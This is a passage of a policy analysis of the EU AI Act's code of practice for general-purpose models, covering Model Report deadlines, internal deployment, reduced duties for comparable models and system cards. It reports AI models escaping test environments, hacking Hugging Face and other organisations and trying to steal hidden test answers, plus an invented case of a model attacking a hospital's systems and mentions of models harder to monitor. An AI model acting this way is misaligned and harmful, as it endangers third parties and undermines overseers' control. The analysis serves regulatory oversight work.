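Signatories must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, even if nothing has undermined the justification. There are three exceptions:

- The model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report.
- The company will place a more capable model on the market in less than a month.
- The model counts as similarly safe or safer for every systemic risk the company has identified.

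Even an immaterial change disqualifies a model from the exception for unchanged models, so a developer that keeps adjusting the model behind its chatbot will probably lose the exception within weeks. The exception for an imminent successor is easier to use, and a developer that releases a stronger model every six months might seldom have to write a routine update. The code has no rule for a successor that is late. The update should then presumably fall due, since the reason for waiting has gone.

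### A worked timeline

Suppose the developer in the cyber example had planned its model at the start of 2027. All the events are invented, and the deadlines ignore public holidays.

| Date | Event | Resulting duty |
|---|---|---|
| 4 January 2027 | The developer estimates that training will take 3.0 × 10^25 operations | Notify the Commission by 18 January |
| 18 January | It notifies the Commission under Article 52 | Confirm a Framework by 15 February |
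| 15 February | It confirms its Framework | Give the AI Office access by 22 February |
| 1 June | It launches the model in the EU | Deliver the full Model Report that day, or an interim report at once and the full one by 22 June |
| 27 August | It confirms an updated report for a planned tool upgrade | Deliver the update by 3 September |
| 1 September | The upgrade goes live | None, because the assessment and the update are already complete |
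| 4 October | A near miss occurs | Reassess the risk and update the report within a reasonable time |
| 8 November | It confirms the second update | Deliver the update by 15 November |
| 15 May 2028 | Six months have passed since the last delivery | Deliver another update, unless an exception applies |

The first deadline comes long before a model is ready to test. In its guidelines on the rules for general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) says that providers should estimate the total computing power for training before the main training run begins, because they allocate it in advance. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 operations, they must notify the Commission within two weeks. The notification gives the estimate to two significant figures and describes how the provider calculated it.

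A provider may argue in its notification that its model is not among the most advanced and poses no systemic risk, but it must meet its duties while the European Commission considers the argument. The provider cannot cite its safeguards as proof that the model poses no systemic risk, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way to reduce such a risk.

The Framework must be ready within four weeks of the notification and at least two weeks before release, so here the developer needs it by 15 February rather than 18 May. The AI Office would then have the risk tiers more than three months before the release.

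The September upgrade lets the model use a web browser and work for much longer on each task. The developer must repeat the assessment because it had listed longer working time among the conditions that would invalidate its justification. If outside testers get 20 business days, they must start in July. They find that the upgrade raises the success rate of the fully elicited model from 44% to 53%. Adding 11 points for the margin of error and five for gains over the next six months brings the total to 69%, still below the 80% threshold for tier 3.

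The developer completes this update before the upgrade goes live, but the AI Office may receive it two days after the launch. If the developer also uses the 15 extra business days, the full evidence could arrive as late as 24 September, more than three weeks after customers started using the new tools.

In October, a vetted customer asks the model to test the customer's own network for weaknesses. The model finds a route into a neighbouring hospital's systems and begins to attack them, but the customer's staff cut the connection before it gets in. No serious incident has happened, so the developer does not have to file an incident report. But the developer had argued that limiting the riskiest functions to vetted customers would keep the risk acceptable. The near miss undermines that justification because the model attacked the hospital even though the customer had acted honestly. Whether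 five weeks is a reasonable time for the update would depend on how much testing the update required and whether the developer restricted the model in the meantime.

Without these updates, the routine report would have been due on 1 December, six months after launch. The code does not specify when each six-month period starts. Counting from the most recent report seems right, because every update is based on a full assessment and the exception for unchanged models also refers to the last report.

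### Models that stay inside the company

A model can legally count as being on the market even if it is never offered for sale. The European Commission includes internal models used in processes essential to providing a product or service to others, and internal models whose use affects the rights of people in the EU. A developer that used an unreleased model to screen applicants for jobs in its Dublin office would probably owe a Model Report, but it would not owe one if it used the model only to summarise its own meetings.

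Models that a company uses to build their successors are the difficult case, and they are often its best models. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, and cites METR's 2026 estimate that companies' internal models were on average about two months ahead of their public ones.

Pistillo treats the legal position as open. The strongest argument for including such models comes from recital 97 of the AI Act. Under that recital, when a provider builds its own model into its own AI system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for the provider's own use in the EU. On this reading, the Act would cover the model behind a coding agent that a developer gives to its engineers in Paris.

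There are good arguments on the other side. For general-purpose models, Article 2(1) mentions only placing on the market, while for AI systems it also mentions putting into service. Recital 97 also excludes purely internal processes that are not essential to a product for others and do not affect anyone's rights. A company could argue that its current products would work as well without the research model, so the model is useful to the business but not essential to any product.

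Some companies might also rely on Article 2(6), which exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo reads this exemption narrowly, because recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from product-oriented research. EU chemicals law makes a similar distinction between scientific research, which uses small quantities under controlled conditions, and product-oriented research, which includes scaling up production. By analogy, a model trained to have a harmful trait so that researchers can study that trait would be exempt, but a model that helps to train the next commercial model would not.

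The analogy with chemicals law is suggestive at best, because that law can use a threshold of one tonne a year and AI research has no obvious equivalent. EU data protection law supports a broader reading, since scientific research under that law includes technological development and privately funded work. The narrow reading still fits the wording of Article 2(6) better, because few companies would develop a frontier model for science alone. Even if the research exemption does not apply, the reporting duty applies only if the company has placed the model on the market. A developer that keeps a model for its own research can therefore reasonably argue that it need not send a report, whereas California's SB 53 expressly covers risks from internal use.

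If the company later releases the model, the AI Office will learn about the model's earlier use from the Model Report, but by then the model may have spent months writing code for its successor.

### Tests, staged releases and new versions

A research model that a company is only testing does not need a Model Report. Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. Under the code, signatories should also assess risks during development, but they report the results when they release the model.

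For a staged release, the report is due at the first stage that reaches the EU. A stage limited to vetted users, which is one of the safeguards the code suggests, can count even if the developer considers it a trial. The legal definition covers any first supply for use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. If the developer in the cyber example gave 12 European banks early access in April and opened the model to everyone in June, its report would be due in April.

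If the early customers were all in the United States, the report would not be due yet. But if one of them built the model into a product and sold it in the EU, the European Commission would usually treat the developer as having placed the model on the EU market, unless the developer had clearly and unequivocally excluded distribution and use there.

Opening the model to everyone in June could require an update to the model report because the model's use would change. The company may not have to finish that update before the release, since the rule requiring this applies to deliberate changes to the model, and wider access alone does not change the model. If the company also relaxed the safeguards for the public release, it would be offering a different version and would have to complete the update beforehand.

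Whether a release needs a new report or an update depends on the training run it comes from, not on its product name. The European Commission considers a model's life to begin with its main training run, and treats everything the provider later develops from that run as the same model. If a company sells version 5.0 and then trains it further to make version 5.1, it updates the existing report. If version 5.2 comes from a new main training run, it needs a new report.

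The distinction affects when the AI Office hears about the release. The report on version 5.2 is due by launch day. The update for version 5.1 must be complete before launch, but the company has up to five business days after confirming it to send it to the Office. Developers can also merge the weights of two models or train a small model to imitate a large one. The guidelines acknowledge that these techniques make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins.

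### The dispute over agents that left their test environments

These questions became practical in summer 2026 for OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories of the code. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The Next Web reported that the models had used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet and had tried to steal the hidden answers to their own test. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

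OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about the incidents before they became public, according to a Commission official quoted in *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. They also handed over documents voluntarily. Citing a Euronews report, Constantin (2026) writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. On 9 October, the Act's scientific panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents.

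According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked for more information in November. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

In early December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). An investigation could lead to a fine of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales.

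The companies' best legal defence is that the incidents happened during tests. According to a New York Times article summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), it is unclear whether the Act covers the Hugging Face breach, because it generally exempts testing before a model's release. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55(1) gives this view some support because it requires providers to assess risks from a model's development as well as its use.

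A failure of risk assessment would not by itself mean that a Model Report was missing, because whether a report was due depends on which model was involved. OpenAI's two models were Sol, its flagship, and a more capable unreleased model. The exemption in Article 2(8) is a strong argument that no report was due yet for the unreleased model, unless OpenAI had already used it internally in a way that counts as placing it on the market.

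The argument is much weaker for Sol because Article 2(8) covers testing before a model reaches the market, and Sol, a flagship product, has presumably reached it. OpenAI might reply that the tested version differed from the one it sold, perhaps because it had fewer safeguards, but both the code and the Commission treat such versions as part of the same model.

If Sol was on the EU market, OpenAI already owed a Model Report for it, and the breach was a possible reason to update that report. Under the code, the breach would count if it undermined OpenAI's justification, whether or not customers were involved. If OpenAI had argued in the report that Sol could not break into a well-protected company on its own, that argument would have failed. If it had accepted that Sol could do this and relied on safeguards that were switched off for the test, it could argue that its justification still held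 for the public version. It would still have to consider loss of control, because the models had left the environment meant to contain them.

The same reasoning applies to Anthropic if the Claude model in its tests was a version of a model already on the market. Other signatories with similar models should also have considered whether the incidents weakened their own justifications.

OpenAI may have had to report the Hugging Face breach separately. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. An incident report would not replace an updated Model Report, which must explain why the risks are still acceptable.

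Because Model Reports are confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether either company updated a report after the summer. The Commission's questions cover some of what an update would contain. A company that had changed its risk assessment would have to describe the new assessment, and it should report a less readable chain of thought without waiting for the AI Office to ask. The questions do not prove that a report was missing or late.

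## Reduced duties for models judged similarly safe or safer

Companies often release models that are no more dangerous than ones they already offer, such as a smaller, cheaper version of a flagship model. Appendix 2 of the code lets them skip several duties for such a model, including outside testing and the six-month update. To skip them, a signatory compares the new model (the "similarly safe or safer model") with an earlier one whose risks are acceptable (the "safe reference model").

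### The two definitions

Both labels apply to one systemic risk at a time, so a model can be a safe reference for harmful manipulation but not for cyber offence. Under Appendix 2.1, a signatory may treat a model as a safe reference model for a risk if it meets three conditions:

1. The model came onto the market before the code's publication on 10 July 2025. Alternatively, it has completed the full risk assessment, the signatory or other provider has found its risks acceptable, and the AI Office has received its Model Report.
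2. The signatory has sufficient visibility into the model's characteristics, such as its architecture, capabilities, propensities, affordances and safety measures. The code assumes this for a company's own models. It also assumes it for any other model if the company has everything it would need to do the full assessment itself, including the weights.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's systemic risks are unacceptable.

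An older model can therefore serve as a reference even if nobody has assessed it under the code. In a statement that accompanies Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models then on the EU market. All three meet the first condition by date alone, and the code sets no date after which they stop meeting it.

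The other conditions still apply to these models. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) notes that Anthropic decided Claude Opus 4 might have reached the company's threshold for biological risk and added matching safeguards as a precaution. A company that used Claude Opus 4 as its reference for biological risk would need comparable safeguards on the new model, because the case that Claude Opus 4 is safe depends on those safeguards.

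Appendix 2.2 also sets three conditions for the new model:

1. After identifying the model's risks, the signatory does not reasonably foresee any risk scenario materially different from those for the reference model.
2. The model's scores on relevant light-weight benchmarks, which must be at least state of the art, are all lower than or equal to the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error". The signatory may disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
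3. The signatory knows of no difference between the models that could reasonably be foreseen to increase the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is materially greater.

"Light-weight" benchmarks take little effort to run, but they must still meet the code's standards for rigour and elicitation, because the Safety and Security chapter requires signatories to run them under Measure 3.2. A signatory may use a short test, but it may not compare a well-elicited old model with a poorly elicited new one.

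The benchmark condition is worded for tests on which a higher score means more danger, such as a hacking test. On a test of how reliably a model refuses harmful requests, a lower score means more danger. A signatory should reverse the comparison there, because recital (i) requires it to read the code in light of its purpose.

Capability scores are also a poor guide to some risks. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre argues that assessing systemic risks must go beyond traditional capability tests, and describes safety benchmarks for these risks as still in development. Two models may be equally good at programming while one is much more likely to resist being shut down. For loss of control, the judgment that a model is similarly safe or safer therefore depends mostly on the third condition, which covers propensities but only excludes differences the signatory knows about.

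Under the glossary, comparisons are between single versions of a model. If a developer sells a standard version and a less restricted one for vetted biologists, the standard version may qualify for reduced duties while the other does not. Companies could easily overlook the less restricted version. GovAI found that biological evaluations have largely focused on standard releases and have less consistently covered programmes that give trusted users special access.

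### What falls away and what stays

| Duty that falls away | Place in the code | Risks for which the model must qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Tests by independent external evaluators before release | Appendix 3.5 | The risk in question |
| Free access for external evaluators after release | Measure 3.5 | The risk in question |
| Routine update of the Model Report every six months | Measure 7.6 | Every risk the signatory has identified |
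| Published summary of the Model Report | Measure 10.2 | Not specified |

If a model qualifies as similarly safe or safer for three of the four specified systemic risks, its developer needs outside testers only for the fourth. The developer must still update the Model Report every six months if the model is among its most capable and no other exception applies.

Measure 10.2 waives the published summary if the model "is a similarly safe or safer model", without specifying for which risks. Taken literally, this would exempt a model that qualified only with respect to the risk of harmful manipulation, even if it was far better at hacking than any earlier model. It makes more sense to require the model to qualify for every identified risk, as the six-month rule does.

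The signatory must still produce a Model Report. Under Measure 7.3(1)(h), the report must justify how the earlier model meets the criteria for a safe reference model and how the new one meets the criteria for a similarly safe or safer model. If no outside evaluator tested the new model, Measure 7.4(2) also requires the signatory to justify the lack of outside testing. The signatory must still search for risks, monitor the model in use, report serious incidents, and update the report if something undermines its case for accepting the risks.

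The code is less clear on whether the company may do fewer tests of its own. Appendix 2.2 refers to "exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full assessment, which suggests that some reduction is possible, but no measure specifies one for internal tests. Under METR's template, a company may run lighter evaluations to confirm that the model stays within established bounds, reduce monitoring after release, and simplify its reporting. It would still fully assess any risk for which the model did not qualify as similarly safe or safer. METR warns that the template may not fully adhere to the code, and it seems to go too far on monitoring, because Measure 3.5 waives only the duty to give outside evaluators access. A cautious signatory would run its full internal tests unless the AI Office had agreed to a reduction.

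### Telling a tie from a gain

Suppose two models take a benchmark of 200 items and each gets about 60% right. If the items and the two sets of results are independent, the 95% margin on the difference between the scores is

1.96 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 200) ≈ 0.096,

or almost 10 percentage points. A real gain can easily pass as a tie. If the new model is in truth 6 points better, a test of this size will show a statistically significant difference only about a quarter of the time. About 12% of the time, the better model will score no higher than the old one.

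Some tolerance is unavoidable, because the new model must not score higher on any relevant benchmark. If a company ran two identical models on five independent benchmarks of this kind, the second would have about a 4% chance of scoring no higher than the first on all five.

A company that treated every statistically insignificant difference as a tie would benefit from using small tests, since small tests rarely produce significant results. Appendix 2.2 requires the margin of error to be negligible, and 10 points is not. It also requires the signatory to allow for measurement errors with a "sufficiently wide safety margin". The company therefore has to rule out a gain large enough to matter, and failing to detect one is not enough. Medical researchers use similar logic to show that a cheaper drug is not meaningfully worse than an established one.

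Suppose the company has good evidence that a gain of 2 points would not materially increase the risk. The table shows how far different tests could support its claim if the two models got the same score.

| Test | 95% margin on the difference | Rules out a gain above 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 200 items, independent results | 9.6 points | No |
| The same 200 items for both models, with different results on 15% of them | 5.4 points | No |
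| 2,000 items, independent results | 3.0 points | No |
| The same 2,000 items for both models, with different results on 15% of them | 1.7 points | Yes |

Testing both models on the same items narrows the margin of error because related models tend to succeed and fail on the same ones, and only the items on which they differ add uncertainty to the comparison. If they differ on 30 of 200 items, the margin is 1.96 × √30 / 200, or about 5.4 percentage points. Adding items narrows the margin more slowly, since halving it takes four times as many.

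The safety margin prevents the company from benefiting from an imprecise measurement. With the 200-item test, the company would have to assume that the new model might be almost 10 points better, so it would not qualify for the reduced duties. It could then run a larger test or do the full assessment.

No sample size can rescue a saturated benchmark, which would probably no longer count as state of the art.

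### Small increases that add up

A reference model might score 60%, and each of ten successors might score one point higher than the model before it, with tests precise enough to show that every step is below 2 points. The tenth successor would score 70%, a gain that would have ruled out the reduced duties if it had come in a single step.

This is allowed only if a model that used the relief can become the reference for the next one, which the code does not directly address. A company could argue that such a model qualifies, because Measure 1.2 describes the full assessment as four steps, and a model that lawfully went without outside tests has still been through all four.

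The wording of Appendix 2.2 supports the opposite view. If a reference model loses its status, the company may have to complete the "previously exempted" parts of the full assessment for the model that relied on it. A model with exempted parts has therefore not completed the full assessment, which is what Appendix 2.1 requires of a reference model. This reading also fits the Code's purpose better, since otherwise a model could become much more dangerous without outsiders ever testing it.

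On that reading, the company must compare each successor with the original model at 60%, and the reduced duties end by the third release. That release needs the full assessment, including outside tests if the company can find an evaluator. If the risks are acceptable, the model can serve as a new reference at 63%. Capabilities can keep rising this way, but each new reference model has its own full assessment.

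The AI Office can use the Model Reports to detect a chain of models that each relied on reduced duties, because providers have to show in each justification why the reference model qualifies. If the reference model also relied on reduced duties, the Office can ask for a comparison with the last fully assessed model.

### Another company's model as the reference

Appendix 2.1 permits a developer to compare its model with a competitor's open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download, but the weights alone do not establish sufficient visibility. The developer would also need to know enough about the model's training and safeguards to carry out the full assessment itself, and published documentation often omits these details. Without the automatic assumption of sufficient visibility, the developer would have to show in some other way that it knows enough.

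The provider may also struggle to show that a competitor's newer model has completed a full assessment, since the Model Report is confidential. The competitor might confirm that it filed a report, but if it has not signed the code, it may never have written one. This problem does not arise for models from before 10 July 2025.

Published scores are a weak basis for the comparison because providers test their models in different ways. The developer should run both models on the same test items with equally good elicitation, which is possible when the reference model's weights are open. The code gives missing information about a reference model as an example of uncertainty that calls for a wider safety margin.

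A reference model must be safe as well as available, so a developer cannot argue that its model adds little danger because a competitor has already released an equally dangerous one. Some companies' Frameworks contain "marginal-risk" clauses for cases where competitors deploy potentially unsafe systems, but these clauses have no role in Appendix 2. CADE Project reports that the AI Office told signatories in July 2026 to use them only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

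Commitment 6 exempts a model from the code's security duties if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one open-weight model, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model. The open-weight model does not have to be safe, so a developer could be exempt from protecting its weights under the code and still need outside evaluators.

### A cheaper model with new tools

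Suppose the developer in the cyber example trains a small model to imitate its flagship. The flagship succeeded in 44% of runs in the network test, and the small model succeeds in 30%. On these scores alone, the small model easily qualifies as similarly safe or safer.

But each run costs €100 with the flagship and €10 with the small model. With €1,000, an attacker could expect 4.4 successes from ten runs of the flagship, or 30 from a hundred runs of the small model. For someone who attacks many networks and does not mind failing often, the weaker model yields nearly seven times as many successes for the same money. The code's list of risk sources includes scalability, so the developer could not ignore this difference under the third condition. Many cheap attacks on small businesses might also be a materially different scenario, in which case the first condition would not be met.

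If the small model comes with new tools, such as a web browser and a program for running code, the developer must rerun the comparison with the tools switched on, because a benchmark without them does not measure what customers will use. Even a lower score would not show that the model is similarly safe or safer if the tools made a new kind of attack possible.

The small model might still qualify as similarly safe or safer for chemical and biological risks if neither the price nor the tools made a material difference to them. Its developer would then need outside testers for cyber offence but not for those risks.

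### When the reference model loses its status

If a reference model loses its status while other models depend on it, the signatory has six months to find another suitable reference or to treat the dependent models as subject to all the code's duties, including the parts of the assessment the signatory had skipped.

In the worked timeline's near miss on 4 October 2027, the developer's flagship began to attack a hospital's systems. Suppose the developer had released a different small model in September 2027, without new tools, and had used the flagship as its reference for cyber offence. If the near miss gave reasonable grounds to believe that the flagship's risk was unacceptable, the developer would have until 4 April 2028 to act.

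Six months is a long time to keep selling a model after losing the main basis for considering it safe, but other duties can apply sooner. Under the glossary, reference models and the models compared with them are "similar models", so the flagship's near miss could also require the developer to update the small model's report and to restrict or withdraw the small model in the meantime.

The flagship might become acceptable again in November, after the developer adds safeguards. The code does not cover a model that regains its status, but there is no obvious reason to exclude it. The small model would then need comparable safeguards before the developer could rely on the comparison again.

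### The case for and against the relief

The main reason for the relief, given in Recital (c), is that companies need not repeat assessments that are still appropriate to the risks. A developer with a flagship and four smaller models, each from its own training run, would need 20 outside evaluations to test all five for the four specified systemic risks. If the smaller models all qualify, it needs only four, and scarce evaluators can spend their time on the model most likely to pose a new danger.

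The reduced duties could save more work as more models come under the rules. The drafters assumed that only about five to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's page. But they cited estimates that hundreds of models could exceed the Act's computing threshold within a few years, including many well behind the frontier. They wanted the Commission to narrow the rules, for instance by updating the threshold. Until it does, the reduced duties at least mean less work for models that add no new risk.

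The main objection, apart from drift, is that the developer judges its own model. Declaring two models similar is the kind of value judgement that Martino Lena wants developers to disclose. It also removes the outside testers, who are best placed to notice a mistake. In the cyber example, the developer measured a success rate of 31% and the outside firm measured 44%. If the previous model had also scored 31%, the developer might have declared the two models similar, and no outside firm would have tested the new one.

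The code partly addresses this objection by requiring the developer to justify its comparison to the AI Office and to include a safety margin for measurement error. But it gives no figure for a "negligible" margin or a "minor" increase, and the AI Office may not see the justification until the day of release. The drafters recommended that the Office provide continuing guidance on compliance. Setting a maximum tolerated gain or a minimum precision for the benchmarks would make the relief much harder to misuse.

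Outsiders cannot easily tell how often signatories use the relief, because the justifications are in confidential reports. Anthropic's announcement of its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it intends to use for SB 53 and other regulatory requirements, describes risk tiers and safeguards but does not mention the concept of "similarly safe or safer" models. The lack of a public summary would not prove that a company had used the relief, since the code does not always require a summary.

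## What the public sees: published summaries and system cards

Only Measure 10.2 of the code requires signatories to publish anything from a Model Report. The duty is weak because they must publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", softer wording than in earlier drafts, and they don't have to publish one for a similarly safe or safer model. In practice, outsiders learn about new models mainly from system cards, which some companies were already publishing before the code existed.

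### When a signatory owes the public a summary

The word "if" makes the duty to publish a summary conditional, and "insofar as" limits how much the summary must contain. The code does not specify whose work the summary should help. A company could argue that it runs its own tests and the AI Office has the full report, so nobody else needs a summary.

That argument would leave Measure 10.2 with almost no purpose. It also fits badly with recital (e), in which signatories recognise the importance of cooperating with businesses that build on their models, with researchers and with civil society. A hospital that connects a chatbot to its records can help reduce a risk only if it knows which safeguards the developer provides and where they fail. The exemption for similarly safe or safer models would also be pointless if companies rarely had to publish summaries for other models. A company that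 released its most capable model without a summary would therefore need a good reason.

The summary must include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and of the safety and security measures. In the glossary, risk assessment includes deciding whether a risk is acceptable, so the summary should give that decision as well as the test results. Measure 10.2 does not expressly require the summary to include the reasons for the decision, the evaluation methods, any samples or the reports of outside evaluators.

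The developer in the invented cyber evaluation could probably write its summary in three sentences. It would report that it found a high risk without safeguards and an acceptable one with them, that it vets customers for the riskiest functions and filters the model's outputs, and that it protects the weights against professional criminals. Readers would not learn that the outside firm had a 44% success rate or that 5% of attacks on the new safeguards still worked.

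The Safety and Security chapter allows removals from the summary to keep safety and security measures effective or to protect sensitive commercial information. The developer could leave out how its output filter works, because an attacker could use that information. Avoiding embarrassment is not a permitted reason, so if the summary included test scores, the 44% would be harder to leave out. But the developer does not have to mark what it has removed. The measure also sets no deadline, format or title for the summary, so a system card could serve as one.

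### What Article 78 protects

Under recital (d), the AI Office handles everything it receives under the chapter according to Article 78 of the AI Act, which requires the Commission, national authorities and others involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of what they learn. The article protects trade secrets and other confidential business information, inspections and investigations, and public and national security. Authorities must also store the information securely and delete it when they no longer need it. An official could not simply pass a Model Report to a journalist or a rival developer, although the Commission can still warn of a danger.

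Article 78 restricts the authorities, but a company may publish its own report. Measure 7.7 even lists a publicly accessible link as one way to deliver the report to the AI Office. Except for material covered by other people's confidentiality rights or by security law, a Model Report is therefore secret because the company chooses not to publish it.

### How a system card differs from a Model Report

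| | Model Report | System card |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Signatories must write one under Commitment 7 | The code does not require one, though it may serve as the summary under Measure 10.2 |
| Reader | AI Office | Anyone |
| Timing | Due when the model goes on the EU market, with up to 15 extra business days in some cases; later updates | Usually appears with the model; the code sets no dates |
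| Completeness of results | All results relevant to understanding the systemic risks | The company chooses |
| Elicitation detail | A description of how testers elicited the model | Varies; often the model version and its tools |
| Raw samples | At least five random samples from each relevant evaluation | Examples that the company selects, if any |
| Outside reports | Available reports from evaluators and security reviewers | Usually the company's account of their findings |
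| Justification | Detailed reasons, safety margins, and conditions under which the reasons would fail | Conclusions with some reasons; margins and conditions are optional |
| Security measures | All measures, and the attackers they should keep out | Often brief |
| Plans for future models | A high-level description covering the next six months | The company may leave them out |

A system card can also contain much that a Model Report does not need. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, runs to about 210 pages. Roughly a third cover general capabilities and model welfare, meaning whether the model itself might have interests that matter. The tests for chemical and biological weapons take up 16 pages.

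### A recent card checked against Measure 7.3

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is for general use, while Mythos has looser restrictions for vetted users. One risk Anthropic examines is that the model could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. The table compares the card's account of that risk with Measure 7.3. The table omits point (1)(a), which concerns the search for risks beyond the four that every signatory must examine, and point (1)(h), which applies only to companies that claim reduced duties.

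| Point in Measure 7.3 | Mark | What the card gives for this risk |
|---|---|---|
| (1)(b) Assumptions about use | Partial | The two configurations and the vetting of users; little about products that customers build |
| (1)(c) Risk modelling | Partial | The kind of attacker and the difficulty of the many steps, but no pathway in full |
| (1)(d) Risk with and without safeguards | Partial | "Low, but still not negligible" with safeguards; no separate estimate without them |
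| (1)(e) All relevant results | Partial | Scores from automated tests and ratings by experts; readers cannot tell whether others exist |
| (1)(e)(i) and (ii) Conduct and tasks | Partial | Short descriptions; the details are in earlier cards |
| (1)(e)(iii) Scoring | Present | Thresholds, the experts' full rating scale, and the flaws of one automatic grading method |
| (1)(e)(iv) Elicitation | Partial | A version without refusal training, with web search and research tools; little about prompts or computing budgets |
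| (1)(e)(v) Comparisons | Present | An expert baseline for one test, and scores for two earlier models |
| (1)(f) Random samples | Absent | None |
| (1)(g) Testers' access and resources | Partial | The model version and tools; for one exercise, also the number of experts and the hours they had |
| (2) Safety measures and their limits | Partial | A list of safeguards, and a reference to a separate risk report for the remaining risk |
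| (3) Security measures | Partial | A mention of controls against theft of the weights |
| (4) Development plans | Absent | No plan for the next six months |

Anthropic does not present the card as a Model Report, so the gaps are not breaches of the code. The card probably contains enough about this risk to serve as the summary under Measure 10.2, though it describes security in little detail.

The card's strongest part is its reporting of test results. On two long tasks about acquiring a pathogen, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. On virology questions with images, it scored 0.58, while human experts had averaged 0.221. It did worse at designing DNA fragments that could get past screening by companies that make DNA to order, meeting all five criteria for only one of ten pathogens. Anthropic plans to drop that test because it doubts that a good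 score means the fragments would work in a laboratory. Anthropic treats the model as able to help people who have basic training and relies on safeguards to keep the risk low.

The comparisons with earlier models show that a change in set-up can reverse the order of two models' scores. Anthropic had recently updated the virology test so that newer models could use their reasoning settings. Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.55 with the new set-up, but Mythos 5 scored 0.56 and Opus 5 scored 0.59 with the old one. Anthropic does not consider the differences meaningful, and readers can see why because the card gives both sets of scores.

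Readers would need the raw material to assess other findings. Two chemistry experts thought the model was about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it 0 on a scale from 0 to 4. The third expert may have asked harder questions or may have used the model badly. Complete conversations would help the AI Office judge which explanation is right, but the card doesn't include any.

The card is also confusing about which version Anthropic tested. Its summary of risks begins by stating that all the evaluations "in this section" used the final version of Mythos 5.1. Two pages later, it states that several scores came from an earlier version without refusal training, because refusals had lowered the model's scores. The first statement may apply to fewer evaluations than it seems to. The AI Office could ask about an apparent contradiction like this in a Model Report.

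The next card, for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, shows a different weakness. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) discusses its results on a harder threshold, for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. Teams used the model for 16 hours on research problems, including one on viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no team had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model is below the threshold, but wants to know what result would have put it above.

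A Model Report should show how close the latest model is to the limit, since the code requires measurable tiers for this risk and details of the safety margin. Without them, a reader can see only that the scores rise from one model to the next.

Public cards sometimes contain information that the code requires in the confidential report. For example, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, which bears on Measure 7.5. In the same card, OpenAI announced that it had added monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever Astra uses tools in the versions it offers to outside users.

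### What signatories say about their public documents

OpenAI published *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* on 31 July 2026, two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began. The statement presents system cards as part of the company's work to support the code. It also mentions OpenAI's public specification of how its models should behave and the outside experts who help test them. It lists "model reporting" among the subjects that OpenAI's internal frameworks cover, but does not mention any filing with the AI Office.

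OpenAI calls its *Frontier Governance Framework* the publicly available summary of its Framework under the code. For models in scope, the company documents the results of its risk assessment in a Safety and Security Model Report and publishes details "in system cards or in other reporting" at launch. This implies that the Model Report and the system card are separate documents. But OpenAI also equates the Model Report with the "Transparency Reports" that developers have to publish under California's SB 53. OpenAI may mean that one document serves both laws, or only that the two reports play similar roles.

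OpenAI does not appear to have published anything labelled as a Model Report or a summary of one. OpenAI's *EU AI Act*, a help page for customers, links to the governance framework and to a site with system cards and safety evaluations, and invites customers to request model documentation, but it lists no Model Report. Anthropic describes its public Frontier Compliance Framework as how it complies with both the code and California's law, but its September card has no label linking it to a Model Report. Such a label would help readers judge the card against the requirements of Measure 10.2.

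Outsiders can already check the public version of OpenAI's framework for possible gaps. The code waives the six-month update if a model's capabilities, propensities and affordances "have not changed". OpenAI's framework waives it if the capabilities "have not materially changed", which is a looser test and leaves out propensities and affordances.

Harmful manipulation may be a second gap. The code requires tiers for this risk, but OpenAI publishes tiers only for the other three specified risks and calls its approach to manipulation exploratory. The company argues that monitoring after release may work better than evaluations beforehand. Anthropic has a tier for manipulation. In its September card, it reported that a version of Mythos 5.1 without refusal training scored within the range for that tier in a simulated influence campaign. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test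 seemed too easy for the model and used simulated people.

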